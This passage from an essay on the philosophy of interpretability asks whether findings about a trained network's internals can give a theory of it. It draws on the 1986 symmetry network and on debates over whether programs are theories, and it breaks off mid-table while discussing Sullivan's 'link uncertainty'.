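# Whether interpretability findings can give an explanatory theory of a trained neural network

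## What a trained network is and what would count as a theory of it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by connections, each of which carries an adjustable number. Programmers specify the form of the function, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers by comparing the network's outputs with examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Anyone who has a network's files can read every number in it, copy it exactly and repeat any calculation it performs, but people do not understand the networks as well as this access might suggest. People specify how these systems learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to find out.

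Those attempts are called mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say the field aims to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their mechanisms, meaning the parts and activities inside a network that together produce its behaviour. They also argue that the field should examine its own assumptions about explanation. One such assumption is that findings about the inside of a network can together provide a theory of it, as findings about the gut provide a theory of digestion.

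### How code, training and weights produce a network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a formula that fixes which operations the computer applies to an input and in what order. The formula has blanks, and the weights are the numbers that fill them. The data are examples, usually inputs paired with the desired outputs. The task is a score, called the loss, that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

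The learning rule changes the weights so that the loss goes down. Training starts from random weights. For each weight, the computer works out the slope of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, and then takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. After many such steps, training stops and the weights are fixed. Training changes the weights but leaves the code that defines the architecture unchanged.

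To use the network, the computer takes an input and calculates the units' values from the input upward. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies the value of each unit below it by the weight on their connection, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias, which training also sets. It then converts the total x to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). These values, called activations, are recalculated for each input using the same weights.

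Most language models use a more elaborate architecture, the transformer. Text enters as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's position carries a long list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that list. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is already at each position. If h stands for the residual stream, then

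h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

so the final state is the encoded input plus the sum of everything the components have added along the way. This is exact only if one sets aside some rescaling steps, but it lets researchers ask what any one component contributed.

### A network of seventeen numbers

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network small enough to work through by hand. Its task was to tell whether a row of six 0s and 1s reads the same in both directions. It has six input units, two "hidden" units between input and output, and one output unit that should come on for symmetrical rows only. There are 64 possible rows, and 8 of them are symmetrical. After 1,425 passes through all 64, training had arrived at these weights from the inputs to the hidden units:

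| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Both hidden units have a negative bias, so they stay off unless something turns them on. Each connects to the output unit with a weight of −8.8, and the output unit has a bias of 6.4, so it stays on unless a hidden unit turns it off.

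For the row 1 0 0 1 0 1, which is not symmetrical, unit A receives 14.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = −7.2 and stays near 0. Unit B receives −14.2 + 7.1 + 14.2 = 7.1 and goes close to 1. The output unit gets about 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4 and squashes this to 0.08, the right answer. For the symmetrical row 1 0 1 1 0 1, both hidden units receive exactly 0 from the inputs, so both stay low and the output unit stays on.

Anyone with a calculator can do the same for the other 62 rows. They would then have a complete and correct record of the network's behaviour, but might still have no idea why these particular numbers work.

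Rumelhart and his co-authors gave the reason in a caption. Weights at mirrored positions have equal size and opposite sign, so one can rewrite what unit A receives as

14.2 × (x₁ − x₆) − 3.6 × (x₂ − x₅) + 7.2 × (x₃ − x₄)

In a symmetrical row every bracket is zero, so the total is zero. In any other row at least one bracket is 1 or −1, and the terms never cancel because the three sizes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, like the place values of binary numbers. A negative total would leave unit A off, but unit B has the same weights with the signs reversed, so one of the two comes on whenever the row is not symmetrical.

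A modern reproduction of the experiment, cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, used slightly different settings and thirty random starting points. Twenty runs solved the task and ten got stuck. Four of the ten ended up answering "not symmetrical" to everything, which is correct for 56 of the 64 rows. Seventeen of the twenty successful runs had the 1 : 2 : 4 pattern, and the other three had somewhat different proportions. The position of the largest weights also varied, from the outermost pair of inputs in the 1986 network to the innermost pair in the run that cybertronai prints in full.

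### Features, circuits and interventions

The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of weights in 2022, and nobody can find the pattern in them by looking. So interpretability researchers have developed ways to break a network into pieces they can study separately.

One kind of piece is the feature, a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as the colour blue or praise. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that look unrelated. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks encode more features than they have units, with features sharing units. Barez and colleagues still consider this a hypothesis, because polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

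If features are spread over many units, researchers have to look for directions in the activations, that is, weighted combinations of units. The main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 others had extracted millions from much larger language models.

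A list of this kind needs checking. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects the behaviour connected with it, and they warn that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may have no causal role. The definition of a feature is itself unsettled. Olah's 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* points out that defining features as what people can name excludes features that people do not understand, while counting any function of the input as a feature makes an arbitrary "car and cat detector" as much a feature as a car detector.

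A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Some circuits cover a whole ability and are tested on a set of examples that use it, while others trace how the network reached one answer to one prompt. Dense connections make both kinds hard to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues addressed this by forcing most weights to zero during training, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then pruned away whatever a simple task did not need.

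Researchers test claims about features and circuits by changing a network's internal values and observing what follows. They may delete a component's contribution (ablation), replace it with the value it had on a different input (patching), or add a feature's direction to the activations (steering). Observation alone cannot test these claims, because a network can contain information that plays no part in what it does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. A successful intervention shows that the altered value matters, but does not by itself identify the mechanism, since the network may have other, undiscovered routes to the same behaviour.

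### Code, weights or mechanisms

One might propose three things as the theory of a trained network: its code, its weights, or a description of the mechanisms that training produced. An analogy from Olah helps distinguish them. The weights are like a compiled program, a long string of instructions that no person wrote in readable form. The architecture is like the machine that runs the program, and the activations are like the machine's memory while it runs. Interpretability is then like reverse engineering the program.

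The case for starting from the code is that it is fully open. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," Simon and colleagues write, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity. But in the thirty symmetry runs, identical code and data produced both successes and failures. Code and data can support a theory of training, and Simon and colleagues want such a theory, a "learning mechanics" that predicts coarse quantities, such as how well networks will perform after training. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. Even a complete theory of this kind might not explain why a particular network gave a particular answer.

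Together with the architecture, the weights fix every output the network will ever give, so no other description can be more accurate. But Millière and Buckner hold that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that describing a network as multiplying matrices or predicting the next token settles how it works.

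Olah is more hopeful about the weights. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody could list its behaviour case by case. The weights are a finite description that covers all the cases, just as a program's code does, and engineers eventually make sense of very large programs. But he adds the condition "if we can somehow understand them". On that view, the weights are what a theory has to make sense of. The symmetry networks also support this view, because the 1986 weights and the ones cybertronai prints are different lists of numbers, yet one explanation covers both, so the explanation cannot be identical with either list.

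That leaves the description of mechanisms, which is shorter than the weights and can hold for more than one network. It can also be wrong, or right about only part of the network. Barez and colleagues give the example of a finding that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris. The finding may identify a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same answer. Even for the tiny symmetry network, someone has to choose how exact the description should be, because the 1 : 2 : 4 ratio fits most but not all of the successful runs.

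### The network and the world outside it

A theory also needs a target system to describe. A second network in the 1986 paper shows how easily targets get mixed up. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained it on 100 of 104 facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees have the same shape. It then completed the other four facts correctly. After training, one hidden unit encoded a person's generation, another the branch of the family, and a third mainly whether the person was English or Italian.

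The claim that these units encode those things is about the network. The claim that the two trees have the same shape is about the families, and one could check it without any network. A claim that people learn about kinship in this way would be about human minds. The paper does not make that claim, and it states that its learning procedure is not a plausible model of learning in brains. Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because a theory might be about the network itself or about human language. Researchers study networks that play chess or Go partly in the hope of learning things about the game that no player knew. A good theory of the network would help with that, but somebody would still have to check the result against the game.

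### Predicting, describing and explaining

Suppose we reverse the sign of one weight in the symmetry network, the −3.6 from input 2 to hidden unit A. The explanation lets us predict the effect almost at once. Inputs 2 and 5 no longer cancel in unit A, so when both are on they add 7.2 to its total. Unit A then turns on for the four symmetrical rows in which both inputs are 1, and the network wrongly rejects those rows. It classifies the other sixty rows as before.

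The person with the calculator could reach the same result by redoing all 64 sums, so prediction alone does not separate the two. Someone who knew only that the network detects symmetry could predict the unaltered network perfectly without seeing its weights, but would have no basis for a prediction once a weight changed. A list of which hidden unit is on for which row accurately describes the inside of the network but does not explain the pattern. An explanation identifies what makes the difference, which here is the cancelling of mirrored weights. This fits the account of causes that Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science, in which one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Philosophers disagree about what more an explanation needs.

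A caption was enough to explain seventeen numbers. The question is whether networks with billions of weights can be explained in a similar way, by a description of their learned mechanisms that is much shorter than the weights, is true of the internal computation as well as the outputs, and accounts for what the network does and would do if altered. Part of the evidence is philosophical argument, beginning with an older dispute over whether a running program can be a theory or only a simulation. Formal results bear on when a network counts as carrying out a given algorithm, and on whether only one algorithm fits. Experiments on small networks, and on systems whose workings people already know, test whether interpretability methods find the right answer. Interventions in language models apply the same methods where nobody knows the answer in advance. Comparisons between separately trained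 networks help to determine how far a mechanism found in one carries over to others. AI companies have also begun to rely on such findings when they check their own systems, which tests whether the findings are useful.

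## Are programs theories or simulations?

The question of whether a computer program can be a theory is older than today's neural networks. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about computer programs. They wrote programs that worked through problems step by step, as people seem to, and in 1962 they called such programs theories of human thinking "in a completely literal sense". Rapaport, in *Philosophy of Computer Science* (2023), considers this the clearest statement of the view.

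*The Philosophy of Computer Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how Newell and Simon tested a program against a person. They gave both the same problem and compared the program's trace of its steps with the person's spoken account of how they were tackling it. Where the trace and the account differed, Newell and Simon revised the program. They considered programs similar to the differential equations of physics because both determine a system's next state from its present one.

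Other cognitive scientists liked programs for practical reasons. Philip Johnson-Laird pointed out that writing a program forces theorists to spell out their intuitions, and Zenon Pylyshyn valued programs as a way to work out what a large set of interacting principles implies. But Johnson-Laird also admitted in 1981 that any large program meant to model thinking contains psychologically implausible parts, so he proposed distinguishing clearly between the program and the theory behind it. On this view a program is a way of expressing a theory, which is a weaker claim than the one from 1962. Herbert Simon himself later wavered between the two claims.

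### Moor's objections

The philosopher James Moor argued in his 1978 paper *Three Myths of Computer Science* that it is a myth that programs are theories. He held that a theory is a set of laws people use to explain and predict events, and that it must be possible to state the theory without the program. He gave several reasons why a program doesn't meet these requirements.

One objection to calling programs theories is grammatical. A program consists of instructions, which can't be true or false the way a theory's statements can. Rapaport replies that instructions can carry the same information as statements. "Walk three paces north, turn left, walk five paces and dig" carries the same information as the statement that the treasure lies three paces north and five paces west. He adds that programmers can read programs in some languages, such as Prolog, either as instructions or as statements.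 The objection seems to me to be about wording, which a good translator could fix. It is even easier to answer for network weights, since "the weight from input 1 to hidden unit A is 14.2" is already a true statement.

Moor also pointed to Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking up superficial cues in what people typed. It could keep a conversation going without any theory of psychotherapy. Rapaport correctly answers that this proves only that some programs are not theories. The example does show, though, that a program can match human behaviour without explaining it.

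Moor's most durable objection, which Barn and Clark quote at length in a paper on software engineering, is that even if a theory lies behind a program, nobody can get it simply by examining the code. Someone has to interpret the program, and grouping its parts differently can produce different theories. An example from Rapaport, who uses it for another purpose, helps show why. A program may store a person's details under the labels "name", "age" and "height". If a programmer replaces these with "g100", "g101" and "g102", the program runs exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell that it is about people.

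### Theories as sentences and as definitions

Whether Moor is right depends partly on what a theory is. On the older view in the philosophy of science, a theory is a set of sentences organised as axioms and their consequences. Newton's mechanics would then be the three laws of motion plus the law of gravitation. A program isn't a theory of that sort.

The philosopher Ronald Giere offered a different view, in which a theory defines a kind of system. A system is a Newtonian particle system if and only if its objects obey Newton's three laws and the law of gravitation. Like the definition of a triangle, this definition is neither true nor false. Someone makes a testable claim only when they apply the definition, for example by saying that the solar system is a Newtonian particle system.

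In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere makes the definition more exact by listing the variables that fix the system's state and the laws that determine which states are possible and how they change. A Newtonian system of n particles needs 6n variables, three for each particle's position and three for its momentum, so the Sun and eight planets need 54. An ideal gas needs only pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by the law PV = kT.

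On Giere's view, a claim about a single system can cover a great deal. If the solar system is Newtonian, the 54 numbers that describe its state at one moment determine its whole mechanical history, and the same claim covers the histories it would have had from other starting points. Giere also sees nothing unscientific in studying only one thing, as geologists do when they model the Earth.

Most physicists would reject the idea that Newton's theory is just a definition, though, so in this paper he calls the definition a "model" and keeps "theory" for the general claim that real systems fit it. Below, "theory" instead means the definition. Under either convention, a scientist needs both a definition and a claim that something real satisfies it.

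### Thagard's three claims

Thagard (1982), in *Programs, Theories. And Models*, gives two reasons against treating a program as a theory on Giere's view. A program might seem to qualify because it specifies what information a system stores and what procedures operate on it. One could treat a program for mental imagery as specifying a kind of information processor, then test the claim that people are processors of that kind.

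His first reason is that a program only "characterizes" a processing system loosely. It can exemplify a system but doesn't define a kind of system in the way Giere's account requires. His second is that nobody would want to claim that a mind is just like the system a program produces, because every program contains incidental details that depend on how somebody wrote it. In a 1984 paper he gave the example of a program in the language LISP, which consists of function definitions, though nobody who writes one means that the brain contains LISP functions.

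To deal with the incidental details, Thagard introduces models. In his usage a model also defines a kind of system, but the definition includes features that its users know to be false of the target. A psychologist may define a processor that does one thing at a time while believing that the brain does many things at once. The claim that the brain is such a processor would be false, so the psychologist makes the weaker claim that the brain is very much like one. A program still doesn't qualify as a model, because of the objection about kinds. What it can do is run, and the running computer then behaves like a system of the kind the model defines. This gives him three sorts of claim:

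| Claim | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | The real system is of the kind the theory defines | The solar system is a Newtonian particle system |
| Modelling | The real system is very much like the kind the model defines | The brain is much like a certain one-step-at-a-time processor |
| Simulation | The real system is analogous to the one that the running program simulates | A person solving a puzzle is analogous to the system this program simulates |

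Each claim in the table is weaker or less direct than the one above it. Thagard thinks "this program simulates human memory" is shorthand for the whole chain, in which a running program simulates a system, a model defines that kind of system, and the model approximates a theory.

### Replies to Thagard

Rapaport doubts that programs fail to define kinds. Newton's laws define the kind of system that satisfies them, and a program is related in much the same way to the processes that carry it out. He asks why, if a running process can be a model, the program could not be the theory it is a model of. I think his argument is the stronger one, because the 1982 paper asserts that programs do not define systems in the required way but does little to show it.

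The objection about incidental detail is harder to answer. Rapaport first replies that every theory has the same problem. A theory of thinking written in English contains English words, and the brain doesn't contain those either. A theory with no such differences from its target would be the target itself, and would not be much use as a theory. Newell and Simon conceded something similar in 1956, writing that an analogy works as a theory only at "a sufficiently high level of aggregation".

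Rapaport's second reply is that we can find out which details are incidental by writing the theory as two programs in different languages, checking that both do the same thing in the same way, and disregarding whatever differs. This would work, but it concedes a good deal, because what the two programs have in common is not identical with either of them, and someone has to describe it before anyone else can use it. That requirement is close to Moor's demand for a theory that people can state without the program, and to Johnson-Laird's advice. Rapaport ends by accepting Thagard's summary of how programs, models and theories are related, adding that both the program and the real system are implementations of the theory.

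### From simulation to emulation

Thagard's chain ends in the claim that a program simulates something. Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. In the most extreme case of simulation, two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs but may have nothing else in common. In an emulation, they also use the same algorithms and the same ways of storing data. Rapaport suspects that these are two ends of one scale, and that the only pure emulation of a system may be the system itself.

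The symmetry network from 1986 shows the difference between simulating a network and emulating it. A short program could compare position 1 of a row with position 6, position 2 with position 5, and position 3 with position 4, and output "symmetrical" if all three pairs match. Its output would match that of an ideal version of the network on all 64 rows. But each hidden unit in the network adds the weighted inputs from all six positions into one total instead of making three separate comparisons, so the program simulates the network without emulating it.

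### The code as a theory of the network

Moor and Thagard wrote about programs meant to imitate a mind, so the target was always something other than the program. In interpretability research, the target is the network itself. Applying the two objections to this case extends Thagard's argument in a way he did not, and both objections lead to different conclusions here than they do for programs that imitate a mind.

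The objection about kinds fails for the code. The symmetry network's architecture is a formula with seventeen blanks, and it defines a kind that includes every system that computes this formula with some choice of seventeen numbers. The theoretical claim that the 1986 network belongs to this kind is true, but the same claim is true of a network with seventeen zeros, which outputs 0.5 for every row. Adding the training data and the learning rule narrows the kind to networks that this training can produce, but that still includes networks from the runs that got stuck in the modern reproduction. So the code defines a kind that is too broad to explain why one member detects symmetry and another doesn't.

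Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make the best case for explaining a network through its code. They note that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who study those lines come to really understand them. The trained weights describe the network completely but are much harder to understand. They conclude that, for now, people understand networks best through the rules by which networks develop and learn. This seems right about what people understood in 2019, but it concerns how such networks come about. Even that understanding is far from complete, since Simon and colleagues still see much work to do on how and why particular mechanisms form.

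### The weights as a theory of the network

With the blanks filled in, the definition applies only to one network and its copies. Thagard expects a theory to apply more widely, but Giere's point about geology suggests that a theory of one thing is acceptable. The claim that goes with the definition is also rich in Giere's sense, because it covers what the network would do with every possible input. Oddly, nobody needs to test this claim, because the researchers have the weights and already know that the network computes this formula with these numbers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) nevertheless describes interpretability as a natural science, though one with artificial, formal objects.

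The objection about incidental detail needs more adjustment to apply to a trained network. Thagard's incidental details were false of the target, since the brain has no LISP functions. A network really does contain all its weights, so the objection weakens to the claim that many true details make no difference to what the network does.

The order of the units is the simplest case. Suppose three units in one layer have the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and a unit above receives them through the weights 3, −1 and 4. Its total is 0.6 − 0.9 + 2.0 = 1.7. If the first two units swap places and each keeps all its connections, the values arrive as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 through the weights −1, 3 and 4, and the total is still 1.7. The values further up the network also stay the same.

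Three units can be ordered in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. A network with two hidden layers of three units each therefore has 3! × 3! = 36 arrangements. Unless two units in a layer have identical weights, these are 36 different lists of numbers for the same function. In the symmetry network, swapping units A and B gives a second list for the same function. For a single layer of 1,000 units, the number of orders has 2,568 digits.

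One could define the kind as "any network with these weights, in any order of the units". This would be a proper definition without the arbitrary ordering, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network better, because someone would still have to find out which of the remaining facts matter. In the symmetry network, changing one weight from 14.2 to 14.3 alters none of the 64 answers, while reversing the sign of a much smaller weight makes four of them wrong. The list of weights doesn't show which of these changes affects the answers.

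A programmer who wrote code by hand could often tell us what a number in it is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that building a program means building a theory of it, a body of knowledge that programmers need when they later change the program. Nobody ever had that knowledge of a trained network, where no one chose a number such as 14.2 and so there is no one to ask what it is for.

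### A stated algorithm as a theory of the network

The caption in the 1986 paper can be turned into a definition of the kind Giere describes. A system is a mirror-cancelling detector if and only if:

1. it adds up its inputs using weights that are equal in size and opposite in sign at mirrored positions;
2. the sizes are such that the total is zero only when every mirrored pair matches;
3. it does the same with all the signs reversed, and answers "symmetrical" only when neither total is clearly above zero.

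This leaves out the order of the units and the exact numbers but keeps the facts that matter. Unlike the claim about the weights, the claim that a given network is a mirror-cancelling detector could turn out to be false. A larger network might give the same 64 answers by using eight hidden units to recognise the eight symmetrical rows, one unit per row, and it would not be a mirror-cancelling detector.

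The strictness of the definition determines which of Thagard's claims one can make. If it required sizes in the exact ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the 1986 network would not meet it, because 14.2 is only 3.94 times 3.6. One could then say that the network is very much like such a system, which is a modelling claim. With the looser wording above, and some allowance for rounding, one can make the theoretical claim that the network is such a system.

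Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a useful intermediate language would let people construct powerful networks directly, without training them. That is a demanding standard for descriptions of this sort, but the definition of a mirror-cancelling detector meets it on a very small scale. Hidden unit A has the weights 40, −10, 20, −20, 10 and −40, and B has the same weights with the signs reversed. Both hidden biases are −5, both connections to the output unit are −10, and the output bias is 5. For a symmetrical row, both hidden units stay near 0 and the output is about 0.99. For any other row, one of them receives at least 10 − 5 = 5 and turns on, and the output falls below 0.01. The network classifies all 64 rows correctly without any training.

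For networks that recognise images or play Go, Lillicrap and Kording could only say what such a language would make possible. They also concede that the brain may have no compact description under any realistic assumption, and the same could be true of a large network. Researchers might then have nothing to state at a level between the code and the weights.

Moor's point about grouping applies here too. The total that unit A receives can be written as three differences between mirrored inputs, as in the 1986 explanation. It can also be written as

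(14.2x₁ − 3.6x₂ + 7.2x₃) − (14.2x₆ − 3.6x₅ + 7.2x₄)

On this reading, the network turns each half of the row into a number, with a different number for each of the eight possible halves, and subtracts one from the other. Here "it checks three pairs" and "it compares two numbers" can be treated as two descriptions of the same algorithm, even though they sound different, because the unit performs a single addition and no intermediate value inside the network supports one reading over the other. In a network with more layers, one reading might predict an intermediate value that the other does not, which researchers could then look for.

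### What a running copy is

Researchers usually study a network by running a copy of it. On Rapaport's scale from simulation to emulation, the copy is as close to pure emulation as possible. It produces the same outputs through the same calculations and intermediate values, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

*Computer Simulations in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several definitions of simulation. In the narrowest, a simulation is a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. This definition fits a weather simulation, where the equations approximate the air and the program approximates the equations. It doesn't fit a copy of a neural network, because the network is itself a calculation and the copy carries out that calculation. A more general definition includes any system that people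 believe, or hope, is enough like another that they can study one to learn about the other. In the 1950s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working scale model of San Francisco Bay, with real water, for this purpose. Under this definition a copy of a network is a simulation of it, but each of two identical clocks would also be a simulation of the other.

Thagard's conclusion stops applying here. He said that a program, when it runs, simulates a system, and his account assumes that the running program differs from its target. A simulated hurricane, for example, produces no wind or rain. But a program that runs the network's own code and weights is another instance of the network. Calling it a simulation would add little, and it isn't a theory of the network either, because a second instance of something doesn't explain it.

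A trained network is an unusually good subject for experiments because researchers can alter it and then restore it exactly, which nobody can do with a brain. They still need some caution when drawing conclusions about a copy in public use, because it may receive different inputs and have different software around it.

The word "simulation" keeps its older meaning for things that stand in for the network without being copies of it, such as the program that compares three pairs. A simplified replacement that reproduced some of the network's internal steps would lie further along the scale. The older meaning also applies when the target is outside the network, as when linguists study a language model to learn about human language.

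## Networks as theories of language, minds and the physical world

A linguist who studies a language model to learn about human language claims both that the network works in a certain way and that people resemble it in that respect. Psychologists were already arguing about the second kind of claim in the 1980s and 1990s, when many of them built small neural networks to imitate how people read, remember and form words, an approach they called connectionism.

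### Connectionist networks as theories of the mind

The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of such theories. If a network reads words aloud about as well as people do, its success may depend on details that no theory of reading mentions, such as the number of units, the learning rule or the way researchers score its answers. Until researchers find out what its success depends on, building the network has not explained how it reads or how people do. McCloskey thought networks could still be useful in the way laboratory animals are, as simpler systems that researchers study while developing a theory.

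In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, another psychologist, Green, contrasted a network's units with the genes in Mendel's theory of heredity. Mendel could not observe genes, but every gene he postulated accounted for a particular trait. Likewise, a computer program for grammar may need a rule that attaches nouns to noun phrases, because its sentences would be ungrammatical without one. Nobody can give a reason like that for including unit 123 in a typical connectionist network, which would probably work about as well without it. If a network with 326 units correctly predicts what people do, this hardly confirms that the mind has 326 units of any kind.

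Green imagines a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to identify which uprisings became revolutions, using data on the economy, public morale and political ideas before each one. The network succeeds, but Green thinks the historian has learned very little about revolutions, because nobody can say what the 72 units correspond to.

Green considers several replies. One is that the theory was about a general type of network, not the exact number of units. He finds this too weak, since hardly any result could refute it. Another is that early atomic theory also postulated vast numbers of unobserved things. He answers that physicists knew where to look for atoms, because anyone who magnified an object enough would reach them. The units of a connectionist network have no such location unless they stand for neurons. Researchers who say the units stand for neurons should use only units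 that behave like neurons, and at the time most didn't. A typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do.

Green's argument is strong against single units, but it doesn't rule out explanation through interpretability. He allows that a simulation adds to knowledge once somebody can interpret its internal activity, and a feature spread over many units can have a definite function even when no single unit does. If the historian found a pattern across the 72 units that tracked the price of bread, and showed that the network's answers depended on it, Green's objection would be much weaker. The historian would still have to check the archives to learn whether bread prices mattered in real revolutions.

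### Language models and human language

Noam Chomsky had long held that children hear too little speech to work out a grammar from it unless they are born with constraints on which grammars to consider. In 2023, Steven Piantadosi replied that language models refute this approach because they master grammar with a "relatively unconstrained" design. He also held that such a network is itself a theory of language, even if people find it hard to say what the theory is.

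In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), Kodner, Payne and Heinz reject both claims. Against the first they cite Marco Baroni, who agrees with Piantadosi that networks are linguistic theories but denies that they are blank slates. In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained several types of network on a small set of examples that fitted two rules equally well, one based on hierarchical structure and one on linear order. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while some other types learned the linear one. So the architecture contains biases, though nobody wrote them as rules of grammar. If Baroni is right, the success of language models is poor evidence that a learner can do without built-in constraints, but it may be evidence about which constraints are enough.

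Kodner and colleagues also point out that children hear at most about ten million words a year, whereas GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion words and pieces of words. That is about 30,000 years of a child's experience. A network that needs so much text may be solving a different problem from the one children solve.

Even where a network's answers match people's, it may reach them differently. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, checks whether a network gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Its items on subject–verb agreement include "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", where the verb must agree with "niece" rather than the nearer noun "senators". Kodner and colleagues found that in every such item the verb agrees with the leftmost noun, so a network could get a perfect score by following that rule, without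 using sentence structure.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often mistakenly infer that a network does what humans do because its outputs match human behaviour or brain activity. Yet when a network labels a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, they rarely conclude that it is unlike a human, and instead adjust it and carry on. Only the reverse inference is sound, that a network that worked as people do should behave as people do. A match is therefore necessary but not sufficient to conclude that a network works as people do, since different mechanisms can produce the same output, as when a digital and an analogue clock show the same time.

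The objection that language models explain nothing because nobody understands them is less durable. Kodner and colleagues compare the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements well by adding circles upon circles but had the arrangement of the solar system wrong. They say a theory's role is to explain, which a black box cannot do. "Black box" was a fair description of language models in 2023, but interpretability research can change how little people know about them. The problem of the two clocks would remain even if people understood a network completely.

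### Models of language or of text

Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, argues that a network's success with English does not show that English lacks a formal grammar. Language models also write computer code, and the syntax of a programming language follows a formal grammar that its designers wrote down. The same inference from success would lead to the false conclusion that Python has no formal grammar.

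In one early programming benchmark, only about 3 per cent of one network's solutions to introductory problems had syntax errors, even though the best network tested fully solved fewer than 4 per cent of those problems. Networks have since become much better at programming, which strengthens an argument that depends on their success.

The argument works against anyone who infers from performance alone that language has no rules, but it doesn't show that the networks themselves lack rules. Veres distinguishes networks that replace rules with something else from networks that carry out rules in another form. The second kind includes small networks trained on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, in which certain units act as counters. Veres doubts that language models contain grammars in this way, but finding out requires evidence about their mechanisms, not just the quality of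 their sentences.

He also proposes calling them "corpus models", after the collections of text they learn from. Developers filter these collections, often favouring edited sources such as Wikipedia, which changes how well the networks perform. The name is useful because what the networks directly model is a selected body of text. But a corpus of Python programs follows Python's grammar, so a network that models the corpus might still reveal something about the language.

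Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks language models can serve as idealised learners, because researchers can control a network's training text and then intervene on its internal values to see what it has learned. He reports evidence that networks learn hierarchical syntax even from the amount of language a child might hear, though he calls the evidence tentative.

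The most defensible use of language models in linguistics is to test claims about what can be learned, because this doesn't require networks and children to share a mechanism. If someone claims that no learner could acquire a certain rule without being born with it, a single network that acquires the rule from similar data, without any built-in equivalent, is a counterexample. A claim about how children learn needs evidence from children. They say "feeled" for "felt" and make similar errors with roughly 5 to 10 per cent of verbs, while the opposite error, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", occurs in English only about 0.2 per cent of the time. According to Kodner and colleagues, networks had failed for decades to reproduce this pattern, including ones that got most verbs right.

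### Sullivan's link uncertainty

The philosopher Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is usually the wrong thing to worry about when a network is used to understand something outside it. Her first example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation, which used a checkerboard rather than a neural network. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on the board to represent residents of two races. Whenever more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. The board ended up segregated, although the rule never moved a coin just for being in a minority.

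Schelling's model is easy to understand, but understanding it shows only how segregation might come about. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that residents' preferences affect where they move, and they obtained some only decades later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Knowing how somebody implemented the model, on a board or on a computer, would not have reduced this uncertainty.

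She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | What it does | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Strong: dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer |
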